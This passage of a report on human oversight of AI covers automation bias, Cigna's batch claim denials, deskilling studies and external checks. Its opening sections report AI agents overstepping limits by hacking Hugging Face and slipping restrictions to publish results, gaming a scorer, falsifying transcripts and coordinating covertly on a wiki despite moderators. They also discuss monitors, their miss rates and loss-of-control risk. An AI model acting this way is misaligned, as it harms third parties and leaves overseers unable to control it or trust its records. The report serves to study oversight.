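| 5 July | After a shared internal service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed testing on 7 July |
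| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way | The attack continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved | It stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

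OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The dates come from OpenAI's account because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response.

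A course on automation bias would probably not have prevented this, because no overseer was deciding whether to accept a recommendation during the attack. The on-call staff on 27 June had investigated and knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but they let the test continue. Practice with similar alerts, however, might have led them to stop it.

Better communication might have helped more. The responders had seen the message board in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or how much the agents' communication mattered. A single timeline of the May sighting, the June alert and the July failure could have shown them the pattern, if someone had been assigned to check it.

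OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. If a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In signal detection terms, this shifts the response bias towards pausing, so OpenAI will presumably interrupt more harmless tests.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim already knowing the details of the incident, and the claim covers only the alert, not how the team would have responded. People also received the June alert, and they decided not to stop the test.

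Like the two caseworkers, METR's three investigators had too little time. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 583 hours, or 97 six-hour working days. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

### When users were present

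OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another set of incidents, which occurred during limited, monitored use by some of its employees of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post results only to an internal chat channel. After about an hour, it found a way around its restrictions and published the results on a public website.

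OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the programming contest had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The consequences were mild because the model had made a useful discovery, but a confidential file would have been just as hard to take back.

In another case, a security check blocked the model, which then got around the check in a series of steps. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome would not be approved. The model openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user, so a better interface could plausibly have helped by pointing the user to those comments at the right moment. Training would have helped only if the user was reading the comments, which is hard to expect when a session can last for days.

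OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though the company gives no percentage.

It judged all the missed actions to be low severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, and only a timeout prevented the damage. In the benefits office, an attempt to stop every payment would be serious even if a network failure blocked it.

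The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring protects only the parts of a company where it is installed, and OpenAI's technical report explains that the company had previously concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research such as the cybersecurity tests.

The first people to notice an agent may be outsiders who have no power over it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, and roughly half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The moderators could see and remove the messages, but they could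 not switch off the agents.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies, not just OpenAI. Nobody can calculate an incident rate from that count without knowing how many agents those companies ran.

### Were these cases of loss of control?

The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or very costly. The breach at Hugging Face came close to meeting the first part of this definition, because nobody was directing or restraining the agents for several days. But OpenAI regained control once it knew what was happening. It stopped the tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down almost all work with the models involved. Although rebuilding the affected systems was expensive, the breach is better described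 as a serious set of unauthorised actions than as a loss of control.

Researchers disagree about how likely a real loss of control is. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last such warning. On this view, the agents showed they could coordinate, find new security flaws and operate unnoticed, and more capable agents could do the same in ways that are harder to reverse.

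OpenAI describes the breach as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems in this test more than a hundredfold. Some people expect better training to make close human oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues object that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

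Part of the disagreement is about whether the conditions will recur. OpenAI's own analysis gives some reason to think they will. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the training that produced the main model. Other developers also train models to work persistently and in groups.

It also matters whether agents would resist being stopped. OpenAI found little evidence that these agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. But the workaround on the German wiki helped agents continue after people had intervened, and on 19 July agents based on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. These incidents show that removing one agent may leave its tools available to the next, but they don't show that OpenAI would have failed to stop agents it was actively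 trying to shut down.

### An overseer who defers and an overseer who does not know

The testers who approved dangerous commands could read the commands and reject them, but they deferred to the agent. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the testers had epistemic access and causal power but lacked attention. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the attack but lacked epistemic access to it.

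AI literacy training and interface design mainly help an overseer who is present when the agent acts. A caseworker who has practised on faulty files may recognise that one unanswered letter is a poor reason to close a claim, and a well-designed screen may show her that the claimant has changed address. Neither helps if the agent closes the claim overnight and the file never reaches her.

The line between deferring to an agent and not knowing what it is doing is not always clear. An alert, which is part of the interface, can bring in someone who was absent. A developer who tires of prompts and turns them off goes from deferring to not knowing. An office that responds to poor attention by adding more prompts may therefore end up with fewer people watching.

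### Limits, monitors, reversible actions and pauses

If an overseer may be absent or uninformed, safeguards have to work without her attention. The benefits office could start by limiting the agent's permissions, so that it can read tax records and draft letters but can't access the payment system. A caseworker would then have to stop a payment herself, however strongly the agent recommended it. But each new task may require new permissions, which is why Anthropic calls isolated environments safe but "high-maintenance". Capable agents may also find gaps in the restrictions, as OpenAI's did.

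Automated monitoring uses a second system to examine the agent's actions and block them, pause the work or call a person. Suppose a monitor catches 89% of the 50 harmful actions among the day's 5,000 (the figure from Anthropic's test) and wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,950 (a figure invented for this example). It would raise about 144 alerts, and the two caseworkers could spend five minutes on each instead of one minute on each of a random 14% of actions. Five or six harmful actions would still pass unseen, and an agent that can alter its records may mislead the monitor too.

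METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems read. A deployer should therefore keep its records where the agent cannot write to them.

A monitor can improve and still miss attacks, as Anthropic's work with the company Apollo Research shows. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen its monitor. Across all the attacks, the share the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to be hard to detect, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the monitor would fail in ordinary use.

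The office can also make the agent's actions reversible. The agent could mark a claim for closure and continue the payments for two weeks instead of closing it immediately. Letters could wait in a queue until the next morning, and the software could keep the earlier version of every file. But some effects spread before anyone reverses them, like the published result that other programmers had already copied.

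Finally, the office could set conditions under which the agent must stop, such as twice the usual number of closures in an hour. It could also follow OpenAI's rule that staff pause the work if they can't explain an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI is developing a way to end tests automatically if the people alerted don't respond, which would also work when an overseer is asleep. But staff may hesitate to pause the agent, because a pause can harm claimants who are waiting for an answer.

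These measures protect the office best if they can't all fail for the same reason. OpenAI learned this from the breach and now aims for several independent controls, so that defeating one is not enough. In the benefits office, the payment system could require a caseworker's own login to stop a payment, while a separate monitor counts closures and a two-week delay applies whatever the agent or the monitor reports. Somebody still has to set the thresholds, answer the alerts and have the authority to leave the agent switched off.

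## What else does effective oversight need from organisations and regulators?

An overseer can respond to an alert or reject a recommendation only if her employer gives her time to look into it and does not punish her for disagreeing. Employers control both through caseloads, targets and discipline. Regulators can require employers to show that the resulting oversight works, although few do so yet.

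### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, a large American health insurer. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, according to internal documents and former employees, a computer compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. If they did not match, the claim went to a doctor, who signed the denial in a batch with others and never opened the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

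The PXDX system was a matching list and not AI in the current sense, but its doctors had the same job as the caseworker who signs a recommended rejection. Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but at five minutes each it would take 25,000 hours, or almost 80 doctors working full time for the two months. A course on automation bias could not have given the doctors that extra time.

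The savings may have depended on reviewing claims quickly. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials estimated this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If both figures are right, reviewing the claims this way would have cost more than denying them saved.

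Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these claims they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. She denied one for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld that denial on appeal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The company expected 5% of patients to appeal, so it would learn nothing about its mistakes from the other 95% of denials.

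Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reports that two members later sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to give claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require.

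Much of the evidence comes from former employees who spoke anonymously, and none of it shows how many of the denials were wrong. The list could have been right nearly every time, but a doctor who spent a second on a claim could not have noticed when it was wrong.

The benefits office should therefore time how long it takes to check a claim properly and set the caseload accordingly. If a check takes ten minutes, 1,000 claims a month take 167 hours, which is too much for one caseworker. The office can then hire a second caseworker or send fewer claims through the system, but it can't honestly say that a human oversees claims nobody has time to check properly.

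Organisations also need to protect caseworkers' authority to override the system, because a manager can discourage overrides without forbidding them, as some did in Poland's employment service. A manager could instead ask caseworkers to explain a random sample of approvals as well as overrides, and the office could promise in writing that nobody will suffer for an override made in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong.

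### Accountable for accuracy or for speed

Employers often respond to careless checking by telling staff that they are accountable. To test whether accountability helps, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for narrower parts of the job, such as response speed, did not have this effect.

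Cigna's scorecard measured how many claims doctors cleared. In the experiment's terms, it held them accountable for the wrong thing, and a doctor who slowed down to read the files would have looked like a poor performer.

The evidence from professional pilots is less clear. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference. But when they looked at the data afterwards, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and it may simply be that careful pilots feel more accountable. An employer also can't order people to feel accountable.

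Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment also found no significant benefit from emphasising responsibility. The results may differ because the students expected to justify their performance to somebody, whereas a reminder on a screen creates no such expectation. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the flight studies are more than 20 years old and involved neither language models nor agents. On this evidence, the office should ask each caseworker to talk through a few randomly chosen decisions every month and stop ranking staff by the number of claims they close.

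### The endoscopists who found fewer growths

Even a caseworker with enough time may gradually lose the ability to judge a claim without the system. Bainbridge predicted this for control room operators in 1983, but researchers have only recently looked for it in people who use AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without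 AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study's design cannot establish that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for the whole period, so other changes at the time could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The results with AI give some support to this explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the unaided rate before it was introduced, although randomised trials have usually found that such tools raise detection.

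Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, was also cautious, saying the study provided the first real-world data that might indicate such a loss of skill. According to the media release on Scimex, the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study and called for work on preventing skill loss.

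A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
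|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Individually, six doctors found fewer polyps than before and five found more.

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the tool. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase,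 and they had also gained up to two years of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, which still seems right after the Norwegian result. An organisation need not be certain that skills fade before checking its own staff, because checking takes few resources and the loss would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Keeping people in practice

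The usual remedies are regular work without the system, rotation between jobs, and retraining when performance drops. Neither colonoscopy study tested any of them.

The Polish result gives a reason to doubt that unaided practice is enough to maintain doctors' skills. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. If AI did cause the decline, this much unaided work did not prevent it. The doctors may have got used to a tool that showed them where to look, and they may have needed feedback on what they missed as well as practice.

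The office could apply this by withholding the recommendation on 100 of its 1,000 claims each month and having a second caseworker independently assess some of those 100. Caseworkers would learn where they had gone wrong, and the office would learn how well they decide without the system, which it needs to know anyway to judge whether the system improves their decisions. Caseworkers whose unaided accuracy fell would go back to practising on old files.

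Under rotation, a caseworker might review recommendations for three months, then spend a month interviewing claimants and assessing new claims by hand. This would also break up monotonous work. But she would need time to catch up on software changes when she returned, and a small office may have nobody to swap with her.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

All these measures assume that human oversight is worth repairing, but Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that repair will be enough. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

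Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on them. Giving that person real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are poor at telling which outputs to reject. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations, based on risk scores, to release defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The policies that call for meaningful involvement never define it, and Green finds little evidence that its usual elements, such as explanations and the power to override, improve decisions.

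Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad systems acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing people, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out the contradiction. If the score is not allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court still had to decide whether the score was good enough.

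The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Later experiments have found that some designs help, including the practice with failures and cognitive forcing, though none removes the problem. Green left room for such findings by calling the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

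He also argues that even perfect oversight would do harm if the system is unjust, because critics would find it harder to get the system withdrawn. This argument is persuasive for a tool that nobody should use, such as one that violates a fundamental right, but much less so for software that compares a salary with an income limit, where catching the errors removes most of the objection to it.

### Making the institution prove it first

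Green proposes keeping human oversight but no longer presuming that it works. An agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved before adopting an algorithm for important decisions.

The justification must first show that it is appropriate to use the algorithm in the decision. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, Green asks how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

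| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

In the benefits office, checking one regular salary against the limit needs little discretion, but deciding whether a family's circumstances justify an emergency payment needs a lot. The same software could therefore suit the first task but not the second, even with a reviewer at the end of both.

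If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must then show that they can oversee it. Green suggests testing the combination with members of the public first, because that is quick, and then with practitioners, before anyone uses it on real cases. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after launch. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because oversight counts as ineffective until the agency shows otherwise.

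Finally, the public or an elected body has to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it.

This would have exposed the weakness in many of the arrangements described so far, because an agency could not win approval just by pointing to an override button. It also has drawbacks. While approval is pending, caseworkers continue to make their own mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually do better than people alone. A laboratory test can miss what happens after six months of routine work. An elected body may also fail to protect small or unpopular groups. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a government savings measure, so approval by politicians would have been a weak safeguard for the welfare recipients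 it pursued.

### Who absorbs the blame

Green's complaint that oversight shifts responsibility builds on Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

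Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police arrested because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The officers could have investigated better, but the chief and the suppliers had put into use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

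Blaming the overseer also removes the reason to fix what caused the error. If the office disciplines the caseworker who missed the old tax record but leaves the record in place, the next caseworker will probably miss it too.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux assumes that overseers will fail and proposes six principles for human oversight, modelled on how democracies constrain officials. Democracies make officials give reasons, limit their terms and powers, have them decide together, and open their decisions to the public and the courts, rather than relying on officials to be wise or honest.

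In the benefits office, a caseworker would have to justify her decisions and would move to a different kind of claim after a fixed period, which gives rotation a second purpose. Someone other than the person who chose the software would judge whether oversight of it is effective. Claimants could see how the arrangement works and challenge a decision in court.

Collective decision-making is the proposal least certain to help. Adding a second person did not help in the cockpit experiments, so a second caseworker should assess the claim without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's answer. Laux derives his principles from political theory, and no experiment has tested them together.

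### Dignity, appeal and responsibility

Defenders of human review can reply that Green measures it by the wrong standard. A person who loses her income may want another person to hear her case, even if a machine would decide it just as accurately. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and an argument by Binns, an academic in human-centred computing, that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. Human review also gives a claimant someone to appeal to and the public an official who answers for the decision.

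These reasons justify keeping people involved even when the hit rate is low. But they give less support to the policies Green criticises, because they apply only if the review is real. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial gives the patient no hearing. Spatola calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater", in which a person is responsible on paper but in practice relies too heavily on the machine.

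Appeal works better, at least for those who use it. In the Cigna case, the company's internal reviewer upheld the denial of the blood test, but an outside reviewer read the medical record and overturned it. An office that values appeal should therefore have someone independent make the second decision, and should not rely on claimants to start the process. It could automatically send a random sample of rejections for independent review, because many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for one, as Green points out.

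Responsibility is the weakest of the three reasons if it means naming a caseworker. If she lacked the time or information to decide differently, putting her name on the letter makes her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for an outcome she had little control over. It would be better to hold responsible a senior official who chose the system and set the caseload.

So the reply refutes the idea of removing people, which Green never proposed, and gives a reason to have human contact even where the algorithm is excellent. But it does not answer his main point, that an agency that says its overseers protect the public from errors has to show that they do.

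### Checks from outside

An office that tests its own oversight has a stake in the result. Outsiders can check that oversight in several ways, but most outsiders would see only part of it.

**Incident reporting.** Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national regulator, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. For the benefits software, the duty will matter in practice only when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. A regulator could learn from these reports that overseers in ten offices had all missed the same fault. It could not use them to calculate a hit rate, because nobody reports a wrongful rejection that nobody noticed, and errors that caseworkers catch in time need not be reported. Even a well-equipped company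 may not know that it has something to report, as OpenAI did not during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Voluntary reports of near misses would fill part of the gap if staff could make them without fear of discipline.

**Independent audits.** An auditor could run the test that Langer and colleagues recommend, checking whether overseers catch known errors. An audit that only reviewed policies and training certificates would have the same weakness as the checklist. Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, so it has no results yet. Those audits might examine how a developer monitors its own agents, but they would not cover a benefits office that uses someone else's software. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it lets the providers of most systems on its list of high-risk uses assess their own compliance.

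**Embedded evaluators** are outside experts who work inside an AI company, with access to its systems and staff. They could see what a yearly audit would miss, such as an alert that the people on call explained away. METR's investigators got this kind of access at OpenAI for six days, but only after the breach. Permanent evaluators might have connected the earlier warnings if they had been free to look where they chose and to publish what they found. So far companies grant this access voluntarily, not under a legal duty, and they can narrow it. Evaluators who depend on the company for their work may also come to share its view of what is normal.

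**Liability.** A company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to check whether its safeguards work, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over logs and test results. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and allows courts to order such disclosure. It is binding but compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A patient harmed by a wrong insulin dose could use it, but a claimant who lost only her benefit would have to challenge the benefits office under national law.

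Liability works slowly and only for people who sue, and it may encourage companies to protect themselves with paperwork. Its effect on oversight also depends on who pays. If the provider can avoid liability by showing that a caseworker clicked "approve", it has a reason to keep a human in the loop whether or not she can catch errors.

So the binding duties on the benefits office mostly apply after harm has occurred, while the checks that could reveal poor oversight beforehand are voluntary or aimed at other organisations. A regulator could change this by asking the office to test its own staff and report their hit rate and false override rate in the assessment that Article 27 already requires.

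### Leaving the system out

Overseers cannot catch some errors because they cannot see the relevant evidence. Suppose the benefits software starts to infer undeclared work from patterns in bank data that caseworkers are not allowed to see. Even with an hour per claim, excellent training and full authority, a caseworker would have no way to tell a right inference from a wrong one.

The office should decide what it will do in this situation before it buys the software. It could let the system recommend approvals but not rejections, so that undetected errors cost the state money rather than leave someone without rent. Or it could use the bank data only to choose which claims a caseworker examines from scratch. She would have to work without knowing why the system picked them, and the choice could still single out one group unfairly. If neither option works and the errors are serious, the remaining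 option is not to deploy the system. Green reaches the same conclusion about algorithms that need constant overriding.

Refusing to use the system has drawbacks, because caseworkers also make mistakes and claimants may wait longer for their money. A fair comparison sets the system against what the office can do without it, including its ordinary human error rate. If caseworkers working alone wrongly reject 3% of claims, a system that wrongly rejects 1% could be the better choice even if nobody catches any of its errors, as long as those errors do not all fall on the same group and claimants have a real way to appeal. The office would then have to justify the system by its accuracy and stop citing human oversight as the safeguard.

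The office faces the same choice again after launch, when a test or a run of successful appeals shows that people are missing more errors than it had assumed. By then the system may be harder to withdraw. If the office has cut its staff and the remaining caseworkers have not assessed a claim by hand for two years, switching off the software could stop payments. One reason to keep some caseworkers in practice is so that the office can still withdraw the system.
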